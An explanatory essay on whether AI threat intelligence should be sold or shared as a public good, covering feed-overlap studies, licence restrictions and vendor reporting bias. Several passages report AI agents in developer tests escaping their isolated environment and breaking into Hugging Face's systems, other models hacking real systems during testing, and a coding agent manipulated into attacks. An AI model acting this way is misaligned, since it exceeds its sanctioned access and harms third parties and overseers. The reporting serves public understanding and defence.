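# Should AI threat intelligence be a private commercial service or a public good?

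## What is AI threat intelligence, and who holds it?

Threat intelligence is analysed evidence about who is attacking or misusing computer systems, how they do it and whom they target. AI threat intelligence covers how people misuse AI systems to do harm and how the systems themselves go wrong. Private companies hold most of it. Companies that run AI models keep usage logs of what users asked and what the model did, and security firms that clean up after break-ins keep the traces intruders left. Each company largely decides for itself what to publish, what to sell and what to keep. The harm can fall on people who have no dealings with these companies, such as the patients of a hospital whose records a criminal has locked. This is why people dispute whether AI threat intelligence should be a commercial service, sold to those who can pay, or a public good open to everybody.

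A case from November 2025 shows how AI threat intelligence depends on private companies. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Chinese attackers had manipulated its coding tool, Claude Code, into attacking about 30 companies and government agencies with very little human involvement. *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026), an article from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on Anthropic's own platform, where staff watch for abuse. The article also says the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods.

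### From indicators to attribution

Suppose a gang wants to steal the wages of clinic staff. It asks a commercial chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a payroll company, tailored to each recipient with details from the clinic's website. The emails link to a copy of the payroll login page. Staff type in their passwords, and the gang uses them to redirect the next month's pay.

Indicators are the rawest evidence. They are technical traces that others can search for or block, such as the web address of the fake page, the address that sent the emails, or the fingerprint of an attached file. Another clinic can load these into its mail filter within minutes without knowing who is behind the attack. Indicators soon stop being useful, though, because a new web address costs the gang almost nothing.

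Attackers' methods last longer than the addresses they use. Specialists call these methods tactics, techniques and procedures, and here they would include harvesting staff names from public pages, having a model write personal emails, and changing bank details just before payday. A clinic that knows the method can protect itself even after the gang has replaced every address, for instance by phoning staff before accepting new bank details. Many analysts describe methods with MITRE ATT&CK, a shared catalogue of attack techniques. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses it to classify what attackers did with Claude, and shows its limits. The group behind the November 2025 campaign used 30 catalogued techniques, but dozens of users whom Anthropic rated a medium risk each used about as many. The group differed from them in letting an AI agent chain the stages of an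 attack together, which the catalogue has no entry for.

Attribution is a judgement about who is responsible. An analyst might notice that the fake payroll page reuses code from an earlier theft and that one person registered both web addresses, and conclude, with a stated level of confidence, that the same gang is responsible. Police need that conclusion, but a clinic mostly doesn't.

The clinic has the emails, the bank has the transfers, and the AI company has a series of requests that individually look like ordinary office correspondence, so none of them sees everything that happened. *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (Johnson, Badger and colleagues, 2016), written for the US standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations pool their evidence to fill gaps and expose errors.

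### Misuse and model incidents

The payroll theft and the 2025 espionage campaign are both cases of AI misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. If the person uses a company's hosted model, that company may notice first, as Anthropic did. Otherwise, the victim will probably be the first to know.

In a model incident, the harm or near miss comes from the AI system's own behaviour or failure, and no user intends it. In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face recognised the break-in before OpenAI did, although the tests ran on OpenAI's machines and OpenAI had the earliest signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool flagged suspicious agent activity on 27 June,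 and the staff on call decided that the test could continue. An internal team had seen related behaviour a month before that. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that a new alert on 19 July led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face a day later. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

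For those few days Hugging Face could not tell a model incident from misuse. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous agent system and refers throughout to an attacker. It considers whether the model was a hosted one that someone had tricked past its safeguards or an open-weight one, whose parameters anyone can download and run. The intrusion actually came from a test running inside another AI company, a possibility the disclosure does not consider. A model incident and misuse can leave the victim with much the same traces, and only the developer's records distinguish them.

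Other developers besides OpenAI have reported such incidents. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta both said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Outside testers can discover these incidents too. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, has published an incident report on unsanctioned agent behaviour during one of its own routine cyber tests.

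### Public goods, private goods and clubs

Economists classify goods by whether the supplier can keep people from using them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A sandwich is a private good because the shop can withhold it and only one person can eat it. Street lighting is a public good because it shines on everyone who passes and no passer-by uses it up. Subscription television falls between the two and is called a club good, because the channel can lock out people who don't pay, but an extra viewer takes nothing from the others.

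Put a report on the payroll gang through the tests. Ten thousand clinics can read it as easily as ten, so use does not deplete it. If the firm that wrote it posts it on the open web, nobody can be kept out either, and the report is a public good. If the firm moves the same report behind a subscription, it becomes a club good, although not a word of it has changed. The access rule makes the difference, and the publisher chooses the rule. (The analyst's working day is another matter: hours that go to one client cannot go to another.)

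Scholars have described threat reporting as a public good for some time. *Information Sharing as a Critical Best Practice*, a chapter on cyber peace, quotes the political economist Elinor Ostrom and colleagues, who in 1990 called information a public good whose costs participants can learn to share. Deibert (2019), in *A Tale of Two Cyber Conflicts*, treats threat reporting as a public good supplied mostly by private firms, and expects too little of it to be produced as a result. The usual reason for such a shortage is free-riding, in which people benefit from something without helping to pay for it. A vendor can solve that problem by charging for access.

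A closed report can be a club good while part of the protection it provides is public. Johnson and colleagues point out that an organisation that acts on a warning also protects others by making it harder for the threat to spread. A subscriber that gets the fake payroll page taken down protects every clinic on the gang's list, including those that paid nothing.

Threat intelligence fits the textbook categories of goods badly in one respect, because attackers can read it too. Any number of defenders can share a published report without using it up, but a single attacker who reads it may make it useless. If a gang learns from the report that defenders know its web address, it moves to another, and a clinic that blocks the old address the next morning gains nothing. This is a reason to restrict circulation that has nothing to do with money, and its strength depends on the kind of evidence. Indicators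 such as web addresses lose their value soonest. A method can stay useful for a good while after publication, since changing it takes the gang real work. Publication also reveals less when an AI company has banned the gang's account, because the gang already knows from the ban that somebody noticed.

Security teams manage this risk with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that sources attach to information and recipients are expected to obey. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the standard from FIRST, an international forum of incident-response teams, defines the labels. RED limits information to the individual recipients. AMBER lets them share it where needed within their organisation and with its clients, while AMBER+STRICT limits sharing to the organisation. GREEN lets them share it with a wider community of peers but not through public channels, and CLEAR sets no limit.

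FIRST did not design the labels to handle licensing terms, so they specify who may read a report but not who pays for it. Arguments about "private" and "public" intelligence often confuse these two questions with each other and with a third, who produces the report. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. Anthropic's staff wrote the study of Claude's misuse at the company's expense, and anyone can read it, so a private company supplied a public good. A government could also use taxpayers' money to hire a security firm to investigate the payroll gang, then show the report only to its own officials.

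### Six sources of evidence

All of these arrangements are limited by what evidence there is to collect. Wehner (2026) identifies six sources in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, a June essay in the newsletter The Attack Surface. Capability tests, the discovery of software flaws and openly available attack tools show what AI could do for an attacker. Underground forums, incident forensics and usage logs show what attackers do with it, though with large gaps.

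Capability tests measure how far a model can get in attacking a simulated network. Government institutes, AI companies and specialist evaluators run them, and any of these can keep the results private. The simulations have mostly lacked live defenders, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would do against a well-guarded company. Once a model always passes a test, that test also can't show how much stronger its successor is. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, and AISI built harder simulations. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models solved the hardest of these in every completed run, with their cyber safeguards switched off. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds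 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours and that the speed of progress had surprised the institute.

Security firms, AI companies and the defenders of large networks learn something similar when they use AI to look for flaws in real software, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to attack. They publish selectively. After Anthropic announced that Mythos had found hundreds of flaws in well-defended code, outsiders argued about how serious the flaws were, whether smaller models could have found them, and what Anthropic's motives were. Without the underlying data, they could not easily settle these questions. Defenders also use different tools from attackers and often work within a narrow scope that criminals would ignore.

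Anyone can download open tools such as PentestGPT or HexStrike-AI, which use AI to probe systems for weaknesses, and measure what they can do. These measurements are useful because criminals use the tools in real attacks. But the results are only a lower bound on what attackers can do, since capable attackers probably have better tools of their own. The maker of HexStrike-AI has already held back parts of it for fear of helping attackers.

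Anyone who can get into an underground forum can read what criminals say about AI there, and security firms do so routinely, but much of it is noise. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of AI in cybercrime communities, describes members using language models to write long, low-quality explainers to build up their reputations, while others complain of falling traffic. The better attackers seem to be elsewhere. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest* (2026) contrasts the forums, where most people type requests into a model, with serious cases in which attackers wrote structured instruction files that made a coding agent carry out intrusions autonomously. An analyst who judged all attackers by the forums would underestimate the threat.

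Incident forensics reconstructs an attack from the evidence it left behind, and the victim and any firm it hires hold the results. Hugging Face reconstructed the July intrusion in hours from a log of more than 17,000 events, but still could not identify the model. Most victims don't get that far. Many never investigate closely enough to learn whether AI was involved, and Wehner cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement. Wehner also expects forensics to get harder as AI systems become better at hiding evidence of what they did.

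Usage logs give the clearest view of AI misuse, and only AI companies hold them. Guru and colleagues examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 separate malicious actions. The share of these users whom Anthropic rated a medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. Monitoring forums or investigating attacks could not produce such figures. They still call for caution, because Anthropic included only banned accounts on which it had enough detail, and it acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise. AI companies also do not necessarily disclose everything they see in their logs.

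Companies that host AI models cannot see how a model is used on somebody else's computer. When hosted models refused to process the attack data, Hugging Face did its forensic work with an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines, and noted that none of the data left its systems. Attackers can run open-weight models with the same privacy. According to Wehner, how many do so depends on whether open-weight models match hosted ones for the price, whether safeguards make hosted models too inconvenient, and whether most attacks need the best models.

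AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The open-weight models are also cheaper. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not repeat the larger jumps that closed models made from April 2026, which would give ambitious attackers a reason to keep using closed models, where companies can monitor them. Even then, an attacker can split the work among several companies' models, so that each company's logs contain only part of the attack.

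## What happens when threat intelligence is sold only to those who pay?

Selling threat intelligence pays for the people who produce it. To trace a gang, a security firm needs analysts, engineers who can take malicious files apart, and sensors in many networks, and it has to pay for all of them before it knows which investigations will produce results. Subscriptions bring in money every year, so the firm can keep its team between investigations. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) quotes the leader of a bank's intelligence team, who put the cost of six or seven staff and their tools at €1 million to €1.5 million a year.

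Firms that sell threat intelligence also point to their scale. They install detection equipment in their customers' networks, so an attack on one customer can warn the rest. A director at CrowdStrike, one of the largest vendors, has argued that attackers caught on a single machine then have to scrap everything they use for attacks. A hospital or ministry on its own doesn't see enough of the internet to force attackers to do that.

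The cost argument is weaker for usage logs, because an AI company has to monitor its own platform for abuse whether or not anyone buys the results, whereas a security firm that loses its subscribers stops investigating. Turning the logs into evidence that outsiders can use still takes staff time, which Anthropic paid for itself in its study of banned Claude accounts.

### Who goes without

Suppose an investigation of the payroll gang costs $500,000. Twenty large firms would each gain $40,000 from reading the report, and 980 small organisations, including clinics, would each gain $500. Each extra copy of the report would cost almost nothing.

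| Price | Who gets the report | Revenue | Left after costs | Value to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 for everyone | 20 large firms | $800,000 | $300,000 | $800,000 |
| $500 for everyone | all 1,000 | $500,000 | $0 | $1,290,000 |
| Free | all 1,000 | $0 | –$500,000 | $1,290,000 |
| $40,000 for large firms, $500 for small | all 1,000 | $1,290,000 | $790,000 | $1,290,000 |

At $40,000 the seller makes a good profit, but 980 organisations go without intelligence that would be worth $490,000 to them in total and cost almost nothing to supply. At $500 everybody buys, but revenue only equals the cost, so the seller has no money for investigations that find nothing useful. A seller who has to choose one of these two prices will choose $40,000.

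If the report were given away, it would be worth $1.29 million to its readers, more than twice what it cost. But no organisation would pay for it alone, because none gains more than $40,000. Thirteen large firms could split the cost at about $38,500 each and come out slightly ahead. Each would do better still, however, if thirteen others paid and it read the published report for free. If enough firms reason this way, nobody investigates the gang. A subscription prevents this free-riding.

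Vendors already do something like charging by size, as in the last row. One bank analyst told Bouwman and colleagues that prices mostly depend on the size of the customer, and another interviewee had seen a vendor cut its asking price by 90%. Two things stop vendors from lowering prices enough for the clinics. Finding, vetting and supporting a $500 customer can easily cost more than $500. And if customers may pass the report on, a large firm can get its copy from a small one instead of paying the higher price. Charging by size therefore depends on a redistribution clause, a contract term that forbids or limits passing purchased intelligence to others.

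The example leaves out attackers, who can also read a published report. If publication alerted the gang and reduced the report's value to every reader by more than about 38%, giving it away would do less good than selling it to the twenty large firms. The example also assumes that buyers know what a report is worth to them, which there is good reason to doubt.

### What subscribers get for their money

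Outsiders know little about paid intelligence partly because licences forbid subscribers from sharing the data, even with researchers. Bouwman and colleagues worked around this when one of them interned at an organisation that subscribed to two leading vendors. The intern analysed the data on site and shared only aggregate results with the rest of the team, which agreed not to name the vendors. The data covered 7,308 reports and 420,173 indicators from 2013 to 2018. The team also collected four free lists of suspicious addresses for comparison and interviewed 14 professionals who worked with paid intelligence, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan.

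The team also gathered 38 prices from public price lists and quotes. Vendors that did their own investigations charged $100,000 to $650,000 a year, while firms that mainly combined other people's data charged $30,000 to $100,000. The team found no vendor that put its prices on its website.

The two feeds overlapped very little. In the last five months of 2018, 13.0% of the first vendor's indicators also appeared in the second vendor's feed, and 1.3% of the second vendor's appeared in the first's. Both percentages describe the same 44 indicators, and they differ because the second feed was about ten times as long. The two vendors might have been following different attackers, so the team also looked at 22 attacker groups that both claimed to track. For these groups, over the full six years, the feeds shared on average 2.5% of file fingerprints, 2.8% of network addresses and 4.0% of domain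 names. Paid and free sources also overlapped little, with less than 1% of the paid indicators appearing on any of the free lists.

When an indicator appeared in both paid feeds, the slower vendor listed it more than a month after the faster one, on average. The sample is small, with the first vendor ahead in 16 cases and the second in 28. Still, a gang can replace a web address in minutes, so many of these warnings probably reached the slower vendor's customers too late to help.

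Low overlap shows that each vendor missed most of what the other found. The second vendor caught 13% of the indicators in the first vendor's feed, which is a sample of everything the attackers used. If the two searched independently, the second vendor caught roughly 13% of the whole. But it's doubtful that they did. If one vendor mostly watches European banks and the other mostly watches Asian ministries, each may cover its own area well, and 13% is too low. If both take indicators from the same public blogs, 13% is too high.

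The overlap figures can't establish which vendor is better, or that either feed is wrong, because nobody has a complete list to check the feeds against. The figures also cover only indicators, and two reports might describe a gang's methods in the same way without sharing any addresses. The sample came from two vendors, seen through one customer that had bought only some of the subject packages on offer. But the team chose generous matching rules, such as treating an indicator as valid for 360 days, so that any error would exaggerate the overlap.

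If two feeds share only about 3% of their contents, about 97% of each is missing from the other, so a second subscription would add many indicators, whether or not the buyer needs them. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026), which used no paid feeds, wrongly cites the 2.5% to 4.0% overlap as a sign that they would add little. It also found that reports the big vendors publish free of charge added 29.6 percentage points of coverage to what defenders could get from other free sources, so commercial firms already supply a good deal of public intelligence.

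The users of paid feeds whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed were mostly unworried about coverage. All 14 valued context, meaning an explanation of what an alert was about, but only half mentioned coverage of relevant threats and only three mentioned price. They liked short feeds with few false alarms because their analysts had little time. One head of a security team said that a paid source had negative value because its false alarms took so long to check. Price probably seemed unimportant because the researchers interviewed only people whose employers had already decided to pay.

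Customers were partly buying a service. A typical contract let them ask the vendor's analysts about ten questions a year, and one customer had half of an analyst's working time. Analysts' hours are a private good, and a vendor could keep selling them even if it published all its reports.

Few customers tested the threat intelligence they bought, and most relied on their analysts' impressions. One bank, after encountering a capable attacker, asked four vendors what they knew about the group and compared the answers with its own evidence. One vendor had nothing, one was completely wrong and two were right. After a few more tests, the bank chose those two. Bouwman told Dark Reading (*Research Casts Doubt on Value of Threat Intel Feeds*, 2020) that buyers don't know what they are buying, and may become less willing to pay because they can't tell good services from bad. Licences make this worse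 by preventing subscribers from comparing their feeds with each other.

Some of the main targets of attacks can't afford to subscribe. Civil society, which covers non-profits and international organisations, was the third most common subject of the two vendors' paid reports, after government and military bodies and financial firms. Few civil society organisations could afford the reports, so unless someone warned them privately, they would not have known what the vendors' customers knew about attacks on them.

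### Newer measurements

Earlier research had also found little overlap between cheaper feeds. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious network addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints, some free and some from a paid service or a closed sharing platform. Most indicators appeared in only one feed, and for several kinds of threat, including spam and malicious software, over 97% did.

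Li and colleagues also checked one kind of feed, lists of computers known to scan the internet for victims, against outside evidence. Researchers in San Diego monitor a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Ordinary users have no reason to contact these addresses, so a computer that contacts many of them is probably scanning. In three months the researchers recorded 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanner feeds together listed less than 2% of them. Even among scanners that had contacted more than 10,000 of the monitored addresses in a day, the feeds listed only about 10%. These feeds cover crude, automated activity, so the result doesn't directly apply to a $300,000 subscription.

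The data in both studies ends in 2018, but newer figures look similar. BSides Las Vegas' *Fragmentation of CTI* (2025), a summary of a talk by the security company Centripetal, reports overlap of 1% to 5% among more than 50 commercial providers, and about 16% conflicting data. Centripetal's business involves buying feeds in bulk, so it has some interest in concluding that a handful of providers is not enough. Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues (2026), in *The CTI Echo Chamber*, analysed 13,308 public reports from two decades and also found that vendors typically overlap little. In their data, a few core vendors may give a broad picture, and each further source adds less.

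In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) tracked how intelligence passes between companies. They wrote harmless programs that behaved like spyware and sent them to 30 vendors. Whenever somebody ran one of the programs, it contacted a new web address. If another company's computers later looked up that address, the team knew the first vendor had shared something. About 67% of the vendors analysed the programs, but only 17% shared what they had extracted.

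Sharing almost always led somebody to block the addresses or take them down, which also protects people who have no subscription. But some vendors waited hours or days to share what they had found, which lengthened the time before a block or takedown by up to 20%. Galloway and colleagues point out that a delay can temporarily give a vendor an exclusive feed, but they did not establish that any vendor delayed for this reason.

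Separate feeds would be an even bigger problem for intelligence drawn from AI usage logs. Two security firms can come across the same gang in different networks, but OpenAI and Anthropic each have only their own logs. If each company sold its findings separately, a customer of one would learn nothing about the stages of an attack that ran on the other's model.

### A few large sellers

Because the feeds overlap so little, a buyer can't easily replace one vendor with another. Competition might still keep vendors in check if there were many of similar size, and Centripetal counts more than 300 providers worldwide. But Hagen (2026), in *The CTI Oligopoly’s Contractual Firewall*, puts the top five to ten providers' share of global revenue at 50% to 80%, based on a market-research firm and a vendor's buying guide. The market-size estimates in Hagen's sources also vary, from $6 billion to $17 billion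 for 2025. The figures support the claim that a few firms dominate, but not much more.

Hagen's main example of growing concentration is Mastercard's purchase of Recorded Future. Mastercard (2024) announced in September 2024 that it would pay $2.65 billion for what it called the world's largest threat intelligence company. Recorded Future had more than 1,900 clients in 75 countries, including 45 governments and over half of the Fortune 100, a list of the biggest American companies. Mastercard completed the purchase on 20 December and said the new business would support its fraud-scoring and identity services.

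The deal put a payments company in charge of who may buy intelligence that dozens of governments use, and at what price. It did not itself reduce the number of intelligence vendors, because the seller, Insight Partners, was an investment firm. Hagen leaves to future research whether customers have had worse terms since then.

### Contracts that forbid passing it on

Hagen's main evidence comes from 34 public documents from 15 vendors, including licences, terms of service and price pages, collected between January and October 2025. Twelve of the vendors prohibit customers from passing intelligence to third parties. The other three, Microsoft, EclecticIQ and Sekoia, limit it. Hagen quotes IBM's rule: "Sharing outside of the licensed organization is prohibited unless expressly authorized in writing". Under terms like these, a hospital that learns of the fake payroll page from its subscription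 can't forward the address to a nearby clinic. Hagen calls the combined effect of these terms a "contractual firewall" between defenders.

The clinic would struggle to get the same information. Minimum contracts commonly run for 12 to 36 months, and only three vendors showed clear prices. One was CrowdStrike, whose small-business bundle costs $59.99 per user a year and includes limited intelligence. Microsoft has a free tier with only community data.

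Not all of Hagen's quotations prove the point. The Palo Alto Networks clause forbids customers to transfer the company's software, which is different from telling someone else about a malicious address. Public terms may also differ from what customers sign. Hagen expects that large customers may negotiate better terms and small ones may face stricter conditions. Bouwman and colleagues' interviews suggest some flexibility, since five of the 14 interviewees named collective procurement among their sources and two worked for companies that use threat intelligence to protect their own clients.

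More importantly, Hagen did not test whether the clauses harm defenders. That would require cases in which a licence stopped a subscriber from passing a warning to another organisation that needed it. Such cases may well be common, but the study contains none.

The most obvious reason for these clauses is money. In the worked example, if one large firm could buy the report and pass it to the other nineteen, the seller would collect $40,000 instead of $800,000 and could not afford the next investigation. Vendors also want secrecy. They vet customers so that attackers can't easily see what defenders have noticed, and they say little about their methods because a capable attacker could learn to avoid them. Bouwman and colleagues accept this, but add that secrecy also benefits vendors commercially by letting customers imagine they have special abilities that nobody can check. Jesus, Bains and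 Chang argue more bluntly in *Sharing Is Caring* that specialised firms have a commercial interest in not publishing what they know fast enough to stop an attack.

The security reason justifies a narrower rule than the one most vendors impose. It is a good reason to keep a fresh address from strangers, but it doesn't explain why a subscriber needs written permission to warn a hospital under attack or to discuss an address the gang abandoned months ago. Protecting revenue explains those restrictions better. That doesn't make them illegitimate, since the revenue pays for the investigations, but a vendor that defends them only on security grounds is omitting the commercial reason.

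Hagen also argues that the clauses conflict with NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, and at one point concludes that they make its sharing "mandates" effectively impossible to fulfil. This overstates the directive. Under Article 29 in *The NIS 2 Directive, Final Text*, member states must ensure that organisations "are able to exchange on a voluntary basis" information about threats, including indicators and attackers' methods. The obligation falls on governments, and organisations may choose whether to share. Hagen describes the article as voluntary elsewhere in the paper. Finland's medicines agency, Fimea, reads it that way too, and its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) lists membership of the national cybersecurity centre's mailing lists as one example of a voluntary arrangement.

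The directive, as quoted in *Chapter VI*, a guide by the law firm Hannes Snellman, says that governments should actively encourage companies that provide cybersecurity services to join these information-sharing arrangements. A vendor that forbids its customers to share its warnings works against that aim but doesn't break Article 29, and neither does a hospital that obeys the licence. The hospital can still tell the clinic about an attack it discovers on its own systems, but the licence forbids it to pass on the warnings it paid for.

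## Do commercial interests change what threat-intelligence firms report?

Commercial interests can affect a report before the vendor licenses it, by influencing where the vendor looks for attacks, which findings it publishes and how it words them. Vendors mostly see attacks on networks where they have equipment, which they install for paying customers. They publish free reports partly as advertising, which favours findings that impress buyers. Governments' reactions to the wording can also matter to a vendor, because some governments are clients and some can shut it out of a large market.

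These effects need different remedies. A rule about publishing might help a charity if a vendor saw an attack on it but left the attack out of its reports. The rule wouldn't help if the vendor never saw the attack, because the charity would need someone to monitor its network. Softened wording matters less to the charity's technicians than to a government deciding how to respond.

### Who appears in public reports

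For *A tale of two cybers* (2020), Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018. Vendors wrote 629 of them. The other 71 came from independent research centres such as Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that investigates digital attacks on activists and journalists.

Maschmeyer and colleagues argue that vendors' public reports are mainly marketing. Buyers can't easily measure how well a security firm protects its customers, so a vendor shows its skill by analyzing a dramatic intrusion. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, called the purpose a "PR-coup" that attracts subscribers and earns the industry's respect. Maschmeyer and colleagues concluded that vendors prefer to report attacks with an unusual technique, a prominent victim and a prominent attacker. They based this on statements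 like Guerrero-Saade's, earlier research and one interview with a vendor's researcher. Attacks on civil society tend to lack a prominent victim and an unusual technique, since cheap methods are enough to get in. The victims also have no money for security products.

The counts fit this account. Of the 629 vendor reports, 82 (13%) mention a threat to civil society. Of those 82, 22 focus on such a threat, 30 treat it as a secondary subject and 30 mention it only in passing. Only eight vendor reports track the use of commercial spyware, which companies sell to governments for surveillance, and two of those eight mention civil society. Over the same years, Citizen Lab's count of countries with spyware servers rose from 12 in 2012 to 51 in 2018.

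Vendors and independent centres also blame different states for attacks on civil society. Vendors made 40 attributions, 35 of them to China, Russia or Iran. Independent centres made 17, only six of them to those three. The rest were to Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain, Kuwait and Kazakhstan, none of which the vendors blamed. Maschmeyer and colleagues explain the difference by the vendors' audience, which is largely North American and most interested in its own adversaries. Vendors that sell to governments, as Recorded Future does, may also be reluctant to embarrass clients or their allies. The counts can't rule out a third explanation, which Maschmeyer and colleagues concede, that Russia, China and Iran really are the main culprits.

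A share of 13% is low only if the true share is higher, and nobody knows the true share. The independent reports can't supply it, because the centres choose cases that involve civil society. The paper's test was also easy to pass. A small proportion would confirm the hypothesis and a majority would refute it, but even perfectly proportionate reporting would probably not have produced a majority.

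Maschmeyer and colleagues also compared vendor reports with data from a helpline that the digital rights group Access Now runs for activists. Calls came from many countries in the Global South where vendors had reported nothing. These data show that vendors missed real attacks, but not what proportion, since they cover only people who know to call. Apart from three operations in Egypt, vendors reported no attacks on civil society in Africa or South America, while independent centres reported 12 in five African countries and six in four Latin American ones.

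The paper's main counts add up, but some smaller figures are wrong. The paper lists the helpline data as covering 17 months, but the dates given, January 2016 to May 2018, span 29. The number of vendor reports on the Russian group APT28 that leave out civil society should be 42, not 39.

### Do vendors not see these attacks, or not report them?

Vendors may publish little about attacks on civil society because they see few of them. A small Tibetan charity doesn't use their equipment or pay them to investigate when it is hacked. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept that their counts can't rule out rival explanations, so they also studied three operations that Citizen Lab had exposed.

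In the first, Tainted Leaks, hackers stole emails from David Satter, a journalist and critic of the Kremlin, altered some of them and leaked the result. Citizen Lab found circumstantial evidence linking the operation to APT28, a group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Of 57 vendor reports on APT28, 15 mention civil society and two focus on it. Yet civil society made up 21% of the targets in the wider campaign that included Satter, and 36% in an earlier APT28 campaign that the vendor SecureWorks analysed. Vendors had known about this kind of target since 2014, when the first commercial report on the group described its interest in journalists.

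It's still hard to say how many of the 57 reports should have mentioned civil society. If every APT28 campaign mixed ministries with activists, nearly all should have. If the group ran separate campaigns against each, 15 may be about right.

The second case, Spying on a Budget, was a crude phishing campaign against Tibetan activists that Citizen Lab estimates cost about $1,000. No vendor reported it, as the theory predicts. But a vendor with no sensors among Tibetan activists would also have reported nothing, so the case doesn't show whether commercial interests or a lack of data was the reason. Six months after Citizen Lab's report, Recorded Future wrote about the same attackers, whose methods had improved by then. Maschmeyer and colleagues take this as a sign that the group had become sophisticated enough to interest a vendor, but Recorded Future may equally have been following up Citizen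 Lab's work.

In the third and most informative case, a group known as Tropic Trooper attacked a Tibetan organisation, but none of the five vendor reports on the group mentions civil society. PwC's report quotes Citizen Lab's research on the group, so its writers had evidently read about the attacks on Tibetans. A 2018 Trend Micro report lists a web address containing "tibetnews" among its indicators but doesn't discuss it. That address could have been bait for officials who follow Tibet, but PwC's omission is hard to explain by a lack of sensors. Maschmeyer and colleagues say none of this is conclusive.

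Civil society featured prominently in the paid vendor reports that Bouwman and colleagues studied, so some firms probably see more attacks on civil society groups than their public reports suggest. However, that category included international organisations, which are more like governments than like a Tibetan charity. Comparing each vendor's paid and public reports would settle the question, but licences prevent researchers from doing so.

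Vendors probably leave out some attacks on civil society that they know about, but missing sensors may well explain more of the gap in reporting, especially for spyware. A dissident's phone is unlikely to run a vendor's corporate software. Commercial interests are involved either way, because vendors put sensors where customers pay for them. If missing sensors are the main cause, pressing vendors to publish more would achieve little, and civil society would gain more from helplines and researchers who examine its devices.

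### Palo Alto Networks and the hackers from "Asia"

Maschmeyer and colleagues could study only finished reports. In February 2026 Reuters described how executives at Palo Alto Networks, a large American security company, had changed the wording of a report.

The background was a Chinese campaign against foreign security software. *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms* (Lee, 2026) describes a notice of 19 December 2025 in which a Chinese securities regulator said that Palo Alto's products had "security issues" and linked the company to Western intelligence. In January a government directive told Chinese organisations to replace the products of about 15 American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto, by the end of June. Some of these firms had much more to lose than others. Palo Alto lists five offices in China, while CrowdStrike, Recorded Future and SentinelOne said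 they made no sales there, according to *Beijing tells Chinese firms to stop using US and Israeli cybersecurity software* (The Star, 2026), a Reuters story.

On 5 February Palo Alto's threat-intelligence team, Unit 42, published *The Shadow Campaigns*, a report about hackers who had broken into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries. It attributed the break-ins with high confidence to a "state-aligned group that operates out of Asia", but it also gave more specific details. The hackers worked in a time zone that includes China, scanned Czech government systems after the Czech president met the Dalai Lama, and left traces on a Tencent server "located in the actors' region". Unit 42 also connects break-ins at Mexican ministries to a trade investigation without saying which country was investigating. Axios' *Hackers breach 37 countries in ongoing espionage campaign* (2026) describes the same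 passage and says it was China.

A week later, Reuters published its account, which Claims Journal carried. Two people familiar with the matter said that a draft had connected the hackers to Beijing and that Unit 42's researchers were confident of the link. They said executives ordered the change because the software ban made them fear retaliation against staff in China or clients elsewhere. The sources did not name the executives or supply the draft's wording.

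Palo Alto's first response included the sentence "Attribution is irrelevant." Nicole Hockin, its vice president of global communications, then said the lack of attribution had nothing to do with China's procurement rules and called any suggestion otherwise "speculative and false". She said the wording reflected how best to inform and protect governments. In the statements Reuters quotes, she disputes the motive but does not address whether a draft had named Beijing.

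Unit 42 gave the group a temporary label because it had not yet traced the activity to a specific organisation, but that doesn't explain why it left out the country. In another investigation, which SecurityWeek covered, the company cited similar working hours, Chinese cloud servers and a login page in Simplified Chinese, and said that a state-sponsored group was probably operating out of China. Tom Hegel of SentinelOne, which had no Chinese revenue to protect, linked the Shadow Campaigns activity to China when Reuters asked.

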